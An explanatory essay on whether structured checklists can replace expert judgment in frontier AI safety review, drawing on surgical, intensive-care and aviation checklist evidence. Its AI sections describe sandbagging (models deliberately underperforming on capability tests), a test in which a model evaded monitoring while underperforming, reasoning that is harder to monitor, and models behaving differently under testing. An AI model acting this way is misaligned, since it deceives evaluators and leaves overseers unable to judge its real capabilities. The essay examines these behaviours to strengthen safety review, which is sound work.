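# Can structured checklists replace expert judgment in reviewing AI system safety?

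## What are checklists and expert judgment, and where does AI safety review use them?

A checklist is a fixed list of items that someone does, confirms or reports in every case. Expert judgment is a conclusion that a person with relevant knowledge draws about a particular case, without a fixed rule that dictates it. Most safety work uses both. Surgeons and pilots, for example, run through printed lists and also make decisions that no list covers. People who review the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) systems now use questionnaires, scoring sheets and standard report formats alongside the opinions of specialists.

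Their reviews mostly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at any given time. A few companies build these models, including Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes the GPT models. The companies run most of the safety tests themselves, and outsiders learn the results largely from what the companies publish. Structured instruments are appealing here because they are easy to repeat, they make developers comparable, and few people understand both virology and language models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes independent audits of AI companies but warns that such audits could decline into a checkbox exercise, even though many of the details that matter "require expert judgment to interpret".

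Developers judge how dangerous a model is partly from its scores on tests of dangerous skills, so a model that hid its abilities by deliberately scoring low, which researchers call sandbagging, would look safer than it is. A reviewer can answer yes or no to the checklist question "Was the model tested for hidden abilities?" The reviewer could also tick yes or no beside "Was the test good enough to rule them out?", but that tick would only record an opinion formed by other means.

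### The documents

Reviewers of frontier models work mainly from four kinds of document.

A model card is a public document in which a developer describes a model's uses, tests and limits. Longer versions are called system cards or model reports. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, is more than 200 pages long.

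A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes it from a checklist of good practices, because the developer must also explain why the evidence gives enough assurance.

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when they appear. It centres on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger stronger safeguards or further review. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four, including the ability to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make a known chemical or biological weapon.

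A risk report is a developer's periodic argument about how much catastrophic risk its models pose. Under the February 2026 policy, Anthropic publishes one every three to six months covering all its publicly deployed models, whereas a system card accompanies a single release.

### Five kinds of instrument

People use "checklist" for several kinds of form, which differ in what their designers decide before anyone reviews a case. The table lists five, each with an invented entry about an AI system's hidden abilities.

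| Instrument | Fixed in advance | An entry on hidden abilities | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action checklist | The steps | "Run the test for hidden abilities before release." | How well to run it |
| Reporting checklist | The disclosures | "State whether you ran the test, on which version of the model and on how many transcripts." | Whether the test was sound |
| Rubric | The scores available and what each one means | "0: no test. 1: a test on a small sample. 2: a test that has caught a model told to underperform." | Which score this case deserves |
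| Argument template | The shape of the case | "The model is not hiding abilities, because …; our evidence is …; we would be wrong if …" | What goes into the gaps |
| Formula | The verdict for any given inputs | "If no transcript scores above 1 out of 10 for sandbagging, accept the test results." | Nothing, once the inputs are in |

In Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1, experts used a rubric to rate how much the model helped them plan a catastrophic scenario, from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights of the kind a world-leading expert might offer). The biologists' median score was 2. Two of the chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, which roughly matches the scale's description of a 3, and another gave it 0. The common scale makes this disagreement easy to see, but someone still has to decide what to make of it.

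A formula goes further and draws a conclusion from recorded inputs by a fixed rule. Researchers on decision-making call this a mechanical, actuarial or statistical judgment. Anthropic uses several small formulas like this. On two long virology tasks, a score above 0.80 counts as notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. On virology questions with images, the threshold is the human expert average of 0.221, and the model scored 0.58. In a third test, the model designs DNA fragments that could get past synthetic DNA companies' screening. The lower of two concern levels requires success on all five criteria for all ten target pathogens, by at least one method, and the model met all five criteria for one pathogen.

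So two of the tests came out above the line and one below, and no formula combines the results. Anthropic's staff concluded that the model may have crossed the threshold for help with known weapons, and they treat it as though it has. People also have to judge whether a score still means much, because a fixed rule can only classify it. The staff doubt that the DNA test measures whether a design would work biologically, and they intend to drop it.

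Argument templates leave far more to judgment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) comes close to a completed one. Its section on misaligned models, those that pursue aims their developer did not intend, rests on eight numbered claims, the first being that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The numbering makes it easy to find the evidence for each claim and challenge a weak one, but it doesn't determine how much evidence is enough.

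### What expert judgment adds

Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 for hidden abilities in what it calls a lightweight audit, which satisfies a checklist item asking whether such a test was done. Staff drew 500 transcripts at random from automated biology tests of a version of the model without the usual safeguards, and 300 from automated cybersecurity tests. A grader model rated the transcripts for signs of sandbagging, and none scored above 1 out of 10.

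An expert reading the same page would probably start with where a hidden ability could do the most damage. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 cannot replace the scarce specialists a team would need to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon. It based that conclusion on weaknesses the model showed, such as poor strategic judgment and a lack of original ideas, but a sandbagging model could show the same weaknesses. The 800 audited transcripts came instead from cybersecurity tests and from tests of help with known weapons, an ability Anthropic already assumes the model has. The conclusion may still be right, and Anthropic found no sandbagging when it monitored the model's use inside the company. But the audit supports the conclusion less than a ticked box would suggest, and only a reader who knows which conclusions depend on low scores will notice.

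How much a clean result shows depends on how often the audit would catch a model that was deliberately underperforming, and Anthropic's account of the audit does not give that figure. One reason to want it comes from OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which describes tests in which staff pushed a different model, GPT-6 Astra, to evade monitoring, and it was able to underperform on evaluations without detection. The finding does not transfer directly to Claude, because Astra was acting on instructions and the monitors were OpenAI's, but it does show that a model can deliberately underperform and leave a record that looks clean to a monitor.

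Some evidence relevant to hidden abilities is in a separate part of the system card, where a checklist item on that topic would not direct a reviewer. There, Anthropic measured how well Mythos 5.1 can control what it writes in its step-by-step reasoning. It did better than every earlier Claude model except one, and Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model has become harder to monitor. This matters for any audit that relies on transcripts. A reviewer who fills in the two items separately can miss the connection, even if both answers are correct.

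Experts mainly contribute by choosing what matters in the case at hand, weighing the evidence and noticing what no checklist item covers, but they don't do these things reliably. Two chemists who worked with the same model gave scores of 0 and about 3, which weakens the case for leaving the matter to experts. If either chemist gave only a conclusion, an outsider would have little to check.

### What "replace" can mean

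Replacing expert judgment with a checklist may mean having a non-expert complete the list. An analyst with no background in machine learning could read the Mythos 5.1 system card and record that Anthropic tested for sandbagging on 800 transcripts with a grader model, so using a non-expert looks reasonable for that item.

A bolder proposal is to let the checklist's result decide. The model is released if every box is ticked and withheld if any box is empty, whatever the people involved think. Who fills in the boxes is a separate question. Experts might supply every input to a formula that makes the decision, or a clerk might complete a form that an expert can overrule.

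In the modest version, the expert still makes the decision and uses the list only to structure it. The item on hidden abilities ensures that nobody forgets the subject, and the expert then records how informative the test was. This version doesn't replace anyone, though people often cite its successes in support of the other two proposals. Even if a list helps a specialist remember a step, that doesn't mean a non-specialist could have done the work, or that the specialist should be bound by the list's total score.

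### How a new model goes through review

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) divides risk management into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. A frontier model goes through similar stages, with considerable overlap.

Before a model is developed, company staff write the safety framework, decide which dangers to look for and set the thresholds, but they may not settle how to tell when a model has reached one. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine this, so its recommendations for the industry call for strong arguments rather than a fixed set of tests. Ziosi and colleagues attribute the wider difficulty to a lack of stable scientific consensus. Without that consensus, it is hard to justify using the same checklist for every case.

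The capability tests come next. Anthropic ran most of these on Mythos 5.1, using several versions of the model from different points in training. Testers try to draw out the model's best performance, a practice called capability elicitation, because a low score after a weak attempt doesn't show that the model lacks the ability. For some tests they use a version without safeguards, so that they don't mistake refusals for inability. Outsiders judge parts of the work. Specialists in biology and chemistry scored scenarios on the rubric, independent experts graded research plans that biologists had written with the model's help, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested the model's ability to speed up AI research.

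Anthropic then decides which thresholds the model has reached. Some of the criteria contain numbers. The company concluded that Mythos 5.1 does not pose the risks of automated research partly because it had not seen a sustained doubling in the pace of its own AI progress that it could attribute to AI. Applying that criterion required someone to estimate the pace and judge how much of it to attribute to the models. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the system card for the next Claude model, that the company gathers a lot of data and then decides by "vibes". Mowshowitz thinks most of the resulting decisions are good, but wants to know what test result would have counted as crossing the second biological threshold, which is a fair request that a fixed rule would meet.

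The results go into documents for the people who decide on release. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group reads one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, assesses the remaining risk and advises whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, leadership can approve or reject that advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. Anthropic publishes the system card with the release, but its risk reports follow a separate schedule. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the February 2026 rules require the board and a separate body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve a risk report if the case for going ahead rests partly on how little the company adds to existing risk. An independent reviewer must examine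 the report if the company has cut a significant amount from the public version and the report covers a "highly capable" model, which is a very high bar.

Outside reviewers can also dispute a developer's safety report after publication. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR judged that part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. The evidence included a survey on the use of the model. A reporting checklist would have recorded that Anthropic ran the survey and disclosed the results, but METR objected to the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions, and thought the answers provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

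The audit for hidden abilities is reviewed in the same way. A clerk can confirm that it happened, but Anthropic's staff have to judge whether it was good enough, then whoever approves the release, and perhaps later an outsider who disagrees with both. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, wrote in 2024 that most of the crucial details in a safety case will rest on scientific debate about experiments, however much structure the case has. But much of a review is more routine, such as checking whether the developer tested the version it released or gave the sample size. The evidence has to show which parts of a review each kind of structure works for.

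## What did checklists change in hospitals, and for which tasks?

Hospitals are a good place to look for evidence about checklists because they can count deaths and complications before and after staff start using one. The best-known example is the Surgical Safety Checklist, which the World Health Organization (WHO) introduced in 2008. The operating team goes through its 19 items aloud at three pauses.

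At the first pause, before the anaesthetic, a nurse and an anaesthetist confirm the patient's identity, the operation and the place on the body, ask about allergies, and check that they are ready for heavy bleeding if they expect it. Just before the first cut, everyone in the room gives their name and role. They confirm the patient and the operation again, check that any antibiotics were given within the past hour, and discuss what could go wrong. Before the patient leaves, the nurse confirms that the count of needles, sponges and instruments is complete, and the team discusses the recovery.

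Someone in the room can check most of these answers on the spot. A few items require expert judgment, such as the one where the surgeon describes any critical or unexpected steps. The checklist can't provide that judgment, but it does ensure that the rest of the team hears it in time.

### Did surgical patients do better?

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports a test of a surgical checklist in eight hospitals, including ones in Seattle, London, Manila and Ifakara, Tanzania. The study followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals adopted the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. Deaths in hospital within 30 days of surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with a major complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

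Complications fell at all eight hospitals, but the change was statistically significant at only three. At one of those three, in a low- or middle-income country, the complication rate fell from 21.4% to 5.5%, mostly because far fewer wounds became infected. Staff there gave antibiotics properly to 30% of the patients who needed them before the checklist was introduced and to 96% afterward. The checklist plausibly helped by reminding staff of a step they all knew but often missed.

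The improvement at one high-income hospital is harder to explain. Its complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%, even though its staff had already been completing all six tracked safety steps for 94% of patients and that figure didn't change. The introductions and briefings may have helped, but the researchers couldn't measure how often those happened. Something unrelated to the checklist may also have contributed.

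Atul Gawande, the surgeon who was the study's senior author, said in Harvard's *Surgical safety checklist drops deaths and complications by more than one third* (2009) that "there should be no time wasted in introducing these checklists." His book for general readers, *The Checklist Manifesto*, was published the same year. It draws on aviation to argue that professionals now know more than they can reliably remember to apply, and that a short checklist catches the steps they skip. The book presents checklists as support for skilled people. The equivalent for AI reviews is the more modest proposal, in which checklists help expert reviewers rather than replace them.

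Ontario then provided a much larger test. From July 2010, the province required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist, and they all adopted one. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared about 109,000 operations before adoption with 106,000 after it, at 101 hospitals. Deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. The checklist may still have helped, because the figures are compatible with anything from a 20% cut in the odds of death to a 3% rise. But they are very hard to reconcile with the drop of almost half in deaths at the eight hospitals.

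Both studies compared patients before and after, with no control group. *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015) came closer to a proper experiment. In this stepped-wedge trial, five surgical specialties in two Norwegian hospitals started using the checklist one after another in random order, so those still waiting served as a comparison. Complications fell from 19.9% of operations to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, which could easily be chance.

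The 11.5% covers only operations in which the team completed all three parts of the list, which may be easier in simple cases. Counting every operation after the rollout gives 12.4%, so most of the improvement remains. The mix of surgery is a bigger concern. Orthopaedics happened to start first, so it supplied 55% of the operations with the list and only 33% of those without, and orthopaedic patients had far fewer complications than heart and chest patients. The effect remained after the researchers adjusted for this, but five specialties is a small number to randomise.

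The wider evidence is just as uneven. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* (de Jager, McKenna and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 25 studies of the WHO checklist, only four of which had a concurrent comparison group. Complications fell significantly in 10 of the 20 studies that measured them and rose in one. Deaths fell significantly in 4 of 18 and rose in one. Three of four studies in poorer countries found fewer deaths, compared with none of 13 in richer countries, although a study at one Dutch hospital did find a fall after adjusting for differences between patients.

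Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, are more favourable. González Mariño (2024), in *Safety of surgery*, examined three of them. All three estimated that checklists reduced deaths by about a quarter, and their estimates of the reduction in complications ranged from about a quarter to more than 40%. But González Mariño rated confidence in all three as critically low, partly because they mostly pooled observational studies and did not properly account for the possibility that disappointing results go unpublished. Qaiser, Noman and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, count 12 of 13 studies as showing fewer deaths, but that total must include reductions too small to distinguish from chance.

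The list probably does help, though by less than the 2009 figures suggest, and mostly where staff had been missing basic steps.

### Why the results differ

Ontario had less room to improve. About 61% of its patients went home the same day, and its complication rate before the checklist was roughly a third of the rate in the eight hospitals. Researchers also counted its complications from administrative records, which miss some that a trained observer would catch. But these differences can't fully explain Ontario's result, because the death rate among its emergency patients was 4.5% before the checklist and 4.1% after, a change that was also not significant.

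Surgery was also getting safer anyway. A later study, summarised by Qaiser and colleagues, followed patients from 2004 to 2013 at Auckland City Hospital, one of the original eight hospitals. Their outcomes improved both before and after the hospital adopted the checklist. Haynes and colleagues had pointed out that their study lasted less than a year, which leaves little time for a trend to produce such a large drop. That is a fair reply, but it doesn't apply to the studies that compared periods of several years.

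Many hospitals trained their teams when they introduced the list. At one American centre, 23.6% of operations led to complications before the training and the list were introduced. The rate was 15.9% when the team had attended three training sessions but used no list, and 8.2% when it had attended the sessions and used the list. Taken at face value, half of the improvement came from training alone, though only 73 operations used the list. Ontario required no formal team training, but 97 of its 101 hospitals ran some kind of programme to introduce the list, so a lack of training explains at most part of Ontario's results.

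Some of the largest improvements come from the weakest studies. *Effect of an Office-Based Surgical Safety System on Patient Outcomes* (Rosenberg, Urman and colleagues, 2012) reports that complications at a single plastic surgery practice fell from 15.1 to 2.7 per 100 patients after it introduced a checklist. That is a drop of more than 80%, though de Jager and colleagues cite an estimate that only about half of surgical complications are preventable. Rosenberg and colleagues did not check whether the patients before and after were similar, and no single type of complication fell significantly.

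People may also work more carefully when they know that researchers are studying them (the Hawthorne effect). Haynes and colleagues found that having an observer in the room made no difference to the results. But the teams knew about the study whether or not anyone was watching, so this finding doesn't rule out the effect.

### Recorded use and real use

Defenders of checklists tend to explain the Ontario results by saying that staff weren't really using the list. Almost all of the province's large community hospitals reported using it in 99% or 100% of operations, but Lucian Leape, a patient-safety expert at Harvard, doubted those figures in an editorial on the study (The Hospitalist, *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*).

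Observers elsewhere have found large gaps between recorded checklist use and what teams do in the operating room. More than 90% of the Colorado hospitals that answered a survey said they had adopted the state's version of the checklist. In *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*, Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues (2015) then had staff at ten hospitals discreetly watch 854 operations. The table shows how often teams covered some of the items before the first cut.

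| Item | Share of operations |
|---|---|
| Correct patient and procedure | 95–99% |
| Correct site | 91% |
| Everyone stops other activity | 77% |
| Prevention of blood clots | 65% |
| Anaesthetist's concerns | 39% |
| Essential scans on display | 36% |
| Team introductions | 30% |
| Expected blood loss | 19% |
| Expected length of operation | 16% |

Teams nearly always confirmed the patient's identity and the procedure. They mostly skipped the items that require someone to think ahead and speak up, along with a few factual ones, such as the item about scans. Some of these omissions may be sensible, since people who operate together every day don't need introductions and a routine hernia repair may leave little to discuss. But a hospital can't tell whether an omission was sensible if it records only whether the team used the list.

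Other countries have similar gaps. In five British hospitals, administrative audits recorded checklist use in 95% of operations, but observers saw active participation in 73% and heard the team share all the information in only 55%.

It is harder to show that completing more of the checklist saves lives. One Dutch hospital, which Urbach and colleagues discuss, compared deaths before and after it introduced the list. The odds of dying were 77% lower than before in operations where staff completed the whole list, about the same where they completed part of it, and 57% higher where they left it blank. But a completed list was partly a sign of an easier case, because staff were least likely to complete it for urgent operations and very sick patients.

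In *Causal Analysis of World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist Implementation Quality*, the Norwegian researchers Haugen, Wæhle and colleagues (2019) looked for changes in care that might explain how the checklist improved outcomes. At one of the two trial hospitals, staff gave antibiotics before the first cut in 54.5% of operations without the checklist and 63.1% of operations with all three parts of it. They also used warming blankets more often, and surgical infections fell from 7.4% to 3.6%. These changes in care would be expected to reduce infections, but they look too small to halve them by themselves. If the antibiotics alone were responsible, about nine extra timely doses per 100 patients would have prevented nearly four infections. Other parts of the checklist probably contributed, or some of the fall had another cause.

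### Intensive care and childbirth

The most famous success outside surgery concerns central venous catheters, which are tubes that doctors put into a large vein near the heart. Bacteria can enter the blood through them and kill the patient. In 2004, intensive care units (ICUs) across Michigan began a programme built on five precautions: washing hands, using full sterile barriers, cleaning the skin with the disinfectant chlorhexidine, avoiding the groin where possible and removing catheters that patients no longer needed. Pronovost, Needham and colleagues (2006), in *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU*, report that the mean infection rate in 103 units fell from 7.7 per 1,000 days of catheter use to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months.

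The checklist was only one part of the programme. Each unit appointed at least one doctor and one nurse to lead the work, kept the supplies together on a cart, regularly gave staff infection figures, and had staff stop colleagues who skipped a precaution, except in an emergency. The organisers also wrote to hospital chief executives asking them to stock chlorhexidine, which staff needed to follow the checklist. Only 13 of the 67 hospitals had included it in their catheter kits before the letter, and six weeks afterwards 56 had it in stock. Pronovost and colleagues did not test the parts separately, so the checklist's own contribution is unknown.

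Pronovost later joined Bosk, Dixon-Woods and colleagues in criticising the popular version of the story. In *Reality check for checklists* (2009), they argue that it credits a simple list with results that came from a change in how people worked together. In their view, a technical tool can't solve a cultural problem by itself, and a hospital that copies only the checklist leaves out most of the programme.

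From 2009 to 2011, England's ICUs took part in Matching Michigan, a programme that tried to copy Michigan's technical and behavioural measures, not just its checklist. According to *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England*, infection rates in adult units fell by 60%, although units differed a lot in how they detected and reported infections. In the programme's own evaluation, Bion and colleagues (2013) thought the fall was probably part of a wider national improvement, because units joined in stages and those that joined later already had lower rates before they began. Michigan had no control group either, and its results may partly reflect a similar trend.

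Randomised trials can separate a programme's effect from a trend, and the two largest found no benefit to patients. CHECKLIST-ICU (2016), run by Cavalcanti, Bozza and colleagues in Brazil, assigned 118 ICUs to usual care or to a daily checklist combined with goals for each patient and prompts to the doctors. In the checklist units, 32.9% of patients died in hospital, compared with 34.8% in the others. This difference disappeared after adjustment, although some kinds of care did improve.

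The BetterBirth trial in India is a clearer example. Semrau, Hirschhorn and colleagues (2017) studied more than 157,000 births at 120 health facilities in Uttar Pradesh. Half of the facilities received WHO's Safe Childbirth Checklist and eight months of coaching in using it. After two months, birth attendants at the coached facilities carried out 73% of the recommended practices that observers tracked, compared with 42% at the other facilities. But the rate of deaths and serious maternal complications within a week of birth was almost identical, at 15.1% in the coached facilities and 15.3% in the others.

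Poor use of a checklist can't explain every disappointing result. In India, staff completed far more of the checklist's steps, which would have counted as success if completion were the only measure, but mothers and babies were no safer. Perhaps the gains in completion were still too small or faded too soon, or the facilities lacked the skills and equipment to deal with the problems that attendants found.

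### When the right steps are known

Checklists look most useful in an emergency that has a standard response. In *Simulation-Based Trial of Surgical-Crisis Checklists* (2013), Arriaga, Bader and colleagues put 17 operating-room teams through 106 simulated crises, such as a cardiac arrest or massive bleeding. Teams missed 6% of the critical steps when they had checklists and 23% when they worked from memory. The patients were mannequins, so the trial couldn't measure how many lives checklists would save. But it shows that trained people forget steps under pressure, and that a list written in advance helps them remember most of those steps.

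There is less evidence from real emergencies. The review *Effects of the application of a checklist during trauma resuscitations* describes a study in which overall deaths among injured patients did not change after hospitals introduced a checklist. The odds of death roughly halved among the most severely injured, which would make sense if those patients need the most steps in the least time. However, results in a single subgroup are often due to chance.

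A crisis checklist can also be used only after somebody has recognised the crisis, and recognising the problem is the hard part of diagnosis. Some diagnostic checklists remind doctors to slow down and question their first idea. O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019) tested one such prompt in a randomised trial and found no significant reduction in errors. Other checklists name the possible causes of a symptom, and these can help in some cases.

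Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021), in *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, gave medical students simulated patients to diagnose. The students were right 49% of the time without a list and 75% of the time with a list of 17 possible diagnoses that included the correct one. When the list left out the correct diagnosis, they were right 43% of the time, though the difference from having no list could be chance.

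### Which of these does AI safety review resemble?

Some parts of an AI safety review resemble the first items on the surgical checklist. Checking that the developer tested the version it released is like checking the patient's name, because anyone can look up the answer and a mistake could invalidate every later step. Hospital staff complete such checks reliably, and there is no obvious reason a non-expert reviewer couldn't.

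The central question in a review is whether a model is dangerous in some way that its tests have not revealed, and answering it is closer to diagnosis. There is no agreed set of steps for settling whether a model is hiding abilities. A reviewer who works from a list of known dangers will probably catch more of them, but if the students' results carry over, the list will not help with a danger that its writers didn't foresee.

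Someone reviewing an AI system is worse off than a doctor in several ways. Doctors often find out later whether they were right, and their lists of possible diseases are based on a very large number of past patients. There are few frontier models and, so far, no series of catastrophes to count, so nobody can do the equivalent of the Ontario study for AI checklists. A model might also change its behavior if it detects that it is being tested, which a disease can't do. Reviewers do have the advantage of more time, but this weakens the case for a checklist. Crisis checklists work largely by helping people remember what to do under stress, and someone with a week to read a system card is under much less stress.

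The pause in which people with different knowledge talk to each other may be the part of the surgical checklist that carries over best. If the Anthropic staff who planned the audit of Mythos 5.1 for hidden abilities had met the staff who wrote the conclusion about novel weapons, and someone had asked which findings depended on low scores, they might have sampled the tests behind that conclusion. A checklist could require that conversation before every release. But the Colorado observations suggest that a busy team would tick such an item without doing it, so a company would need someone to check that the conversation took place.

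## How do pilots use checklists, and what happens when the emergency is not on the list?

Advocates of checklists in medicine often point to aviation, where the story usually begins with a crash at Wright Field in Ohio on 30 October 1935. Boeing had entered its Model 299, a four-engined bomber, in a US Army competition. Schamel's *How the Pilot's Checklist Came About* reports that it had outclassed its two rivals so thoroughly that many people saw the final round as a formality. The bomber crashed on takeoff with a very experienced crew, and two of the men on board died.

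According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Model 299 Crash*, an official board blamed the crash on locked tail controls, mainly the elevator, which raises and lowers the nose. Nothing on the aircraft had broken. A survivor's account in the Air Force Historical Foundation's *30 Oct 1935* suggests how skilled pilots could miss the locks. Earlier aircraft used a piece of wood with a red streamer as a lock, but the Model 299 had internal locks, and neither pilot had released them.

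The crash shows the kind of mistake that checklists are good at preventing. The pilots knew how to release the locks, it took a moment, and either of them could have confirmed that it was done. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Checklist* exaggerates when it credits the crash with creating the checklist, because *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists* (Degani and Wiener, 1990) mentions American military checklists from 1920.

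### Two ways to use a list

In the 1980s, most airlines used the normal checklist, the one for routine flights, to verify work the pilots had already done. The pilots first set up the aircraft from memory. One of them then read out an item, such as the flaps, both looked at the setting, and the other announced it ("fifteen") before they moved on. This method, called challenge and response, gives the crew a second chance to catch mistakes and has both pilots check each setting.

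With a do-list, one pilot reads out an item, and the other carries it out and announces the result. The crew follows the list like a recipe. They aren't verifying an earlier set-up, so if an interruption makes them skip a step, they can easily miss the error. Some airlines used a do-list to start the engines and the challenge-and-response method for most other stages.

An AI developer that plans its tests by filling in a template is using a do-list. A reviewer who later compares the template with the test records is doing something closer to challenge and response, and provides much more of a second check than one who reads only the completed template.

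Emergency checklists have similar aims to normal ones, but crews use them far less often. A pilot on short routes may go through the normal checklists up to ten times a day and stop paying attention to them. Few pilots ever need the checklist for losing both engines, so it has to supply steps they may never have carried out on a real flight.

An emergency checklist has to deal with uncertainty about what has gone wrong. *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010), an accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes the instructions US Airways gave its pilots. Pilots had to keep control of the aircraft, identify the problem and complete any urgent steps before turning to the rest of the written procedure. The procedure for losing both engines branched depending on whether any fuel was left and whether an engine restarted.

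### What researchers saw in the cockpit

In a study for NASA, Degani and Wiener observed 42 crews on 72 flights at one American airline, without telling the crews what they were looking for. They also interviewed 15 pilots from seven airlines and read accident files and voluntary incident reports. They didn't calculate error rates, so their study shows how crews misuse checklists but not how often.

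Some crews recited the checklist from memory. At night they took out the card but didn't turn on a light to read it, or they touched the card and left it in its slot. Two of six crews on the Boeing 757 skipped all the in-flight checklists on one short leg, and the first officers said nothing to their captains.

Other pilots gave the correct answer as soon as they heard the challenge, without looking. Many of those interviewed said they had at some point looked at a control in the wrong position and seen it in the right one because they expected it to be there. In 1988, the crew of Delta flight 1141 gave the proper response about the flaps less than a second after the challenge, then took off without extending them and crashed. Degani and Wiener recommend that pilots answer with the actual setting, since they can too easily say "checked" or "set" without looking. This wouldn't have prevented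 the Delta crash, because the crew did announce a setting.

Interruptions caused a different problem, because a paper card doesn't show where the crew stopped. One crew in Denver put off the fuel item because nobody had refuelled the aircraft yet, finished the rest of the list, and discovered the omission about ten minutes after takeoff. Ticking off completed items does help people keep their place. Research on nuclear power plants estimated the chance of a mistake at about 1 in 100 per item on a list without tick boxes, and 3 in 1,000 on a list with them.

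Several of Degani and Wiener's design rules follow from this. The most critical items should come early, before anything can interrupt the crew, and crews should check critical settings again if new information might change them. The last item should be a spoken announcement that the list is complete.

Airlines disagreed about how long a checklist should be. One airline's Boeing 757 checklist had 50 items between engine start and takeoff, while another's had 13. A longer list covers more mistakes, but pilots are more likely to rush or skip it. Managers also added items to show that they had dealt with a problem, which made the whole list seem less important. AI companies will be tempted to do the same whenever a review misses an embarrassing problem.

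### How a crew missed the flaps

Northwest flight 255 crashed just after takeoff from Detroit in 1987. Its crew had not extended the flaps and slats, the parts of the wing that provide extra lift at low speed.

Northwest required the captain to call for each checklist by name, and the first officer to ask about any the captain forgot. Degani and Wiener, drawing on the official investigation, report that the captain called for only the first of the four lists used before takeoff. The first officer didn't ask about the others. He read items on his own initiative and did some of the captain's, which left nobody to check his work.

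Northwest crews usually finished the taxi checklist within a minute or two of starting to move. This crew was busy with new weather information and runway data. By the time they finished, the aircraft had passed the point where the surroundings would normally have reminded them to start the checklist. Investigators couldn't establish why the first officer didn't set the flaps, but he may have been waiting to learn which runway they would use, since that could change the setting. The automatic warning for an unsafe takeoff configuration also failed.

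A better checklist would probably not have helped this crew. They needed to start the list and share the work properly. The surgical teams in Colorado had a similar problem, since they had a checklist but skipped half the conversation it called for.

### US Airways 1549: a list for the wrong altitude

On 15 January 2009, geese flew into both engines of US Airways flight 1549, an Airbus A320, about two minutes after it left LaGuardia Airport in New York. The aircraft was about 2,800 feet above the ground, and the crew had roughly three and a half minutes before it came down in the Hudson River. All 155 people on board survived.

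The first officer had just finished his training on the A320 and quickly found the checklist for losing both engines. Airbus had written it for a failure above 20,000 feet, where its aircraft spend most of their time, and had not considered writing one for low altitude. The early steps, for restarting the engines, called for a speed of 300 knots, but the aircraft never got above 214 after it hit the birds. The engines were too badly damaged to restart, but nothing in the cockpit could show the crew that, so the first officer spent 30 to 40 seconds trying. The crew got through about a third of the three-page checklist and never reached the part about landing on water.

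About ten seconds after the birds hit, the captain started the auxiliary power unit, a small extra source of electricity, without following the checklist. That step came so much later in the list that the NTSB concluded the crew would not have reached it by following the items in order. Starting the unit kept the electrical power on and preserved the automatic protection against stalling.

His other decision was to land on the river. He judged that he couldn't reach LaGuardia, and that if he turned back and was wrong, he would have no other options. Investigators later used a simulator to test whether he could have reached an airport. Pilots who immediately turned towards one landed successfully in 8 of 15 attempts. In one other attempt, the pilot waited 35 seconds before turning, to allow for the time needed to understand the problem and choose what to do, and that attempt failed. One attempt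 is weak evidence, but even the pilots who turned immediately failed almost half the time, and they knew what was coming.

The captain thought he was holding the best gliding speed, but the flight recorder showed that the aircraft was flying slower than that for most of the descent. The low speed contributed to a hard impact that damaged the fuselage. The NTSB attributed his difficulty in holding the right speed partly to stress and workload. It praised the crew's decisions, but it also asked the regulator to require manufacturers to write a checklist for losing both engines at low altitude.

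### Qantas 32: too many lists at once

The crew of Qantas flight 32 had much more time and far more procedures to work through. On 4 November 2010, part of an engine burst on their Airbus A380 as it climbed out of Singapore with 469 people on board. Debris damaged the left wing and many of the aircraft's systems. According to the Australian accident report, *In-flight uncontained engine failure overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (ATSB, 2013), the damage exceeded what the regulators' standard model for such failures predicted.

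On the A380, a computer detects faults and displays the steps for dealing with each one. The aircraft was controllable and had plenty of fuel, so the captain decided to circle near the airport while the crew worked through the steps. This took about 50 minutes, and they often reconsidered whether to keep going or land.

The crew followed most of the procedures but not all of those for the fuel system. Moving fuel between tanks makes sense only if the tanks and pipes are sound. One of the pilots had gone into the cabin and seen fuel leaking from the left wing, and the crew didn't know what was still intact, so they decided not to start any more transfers.

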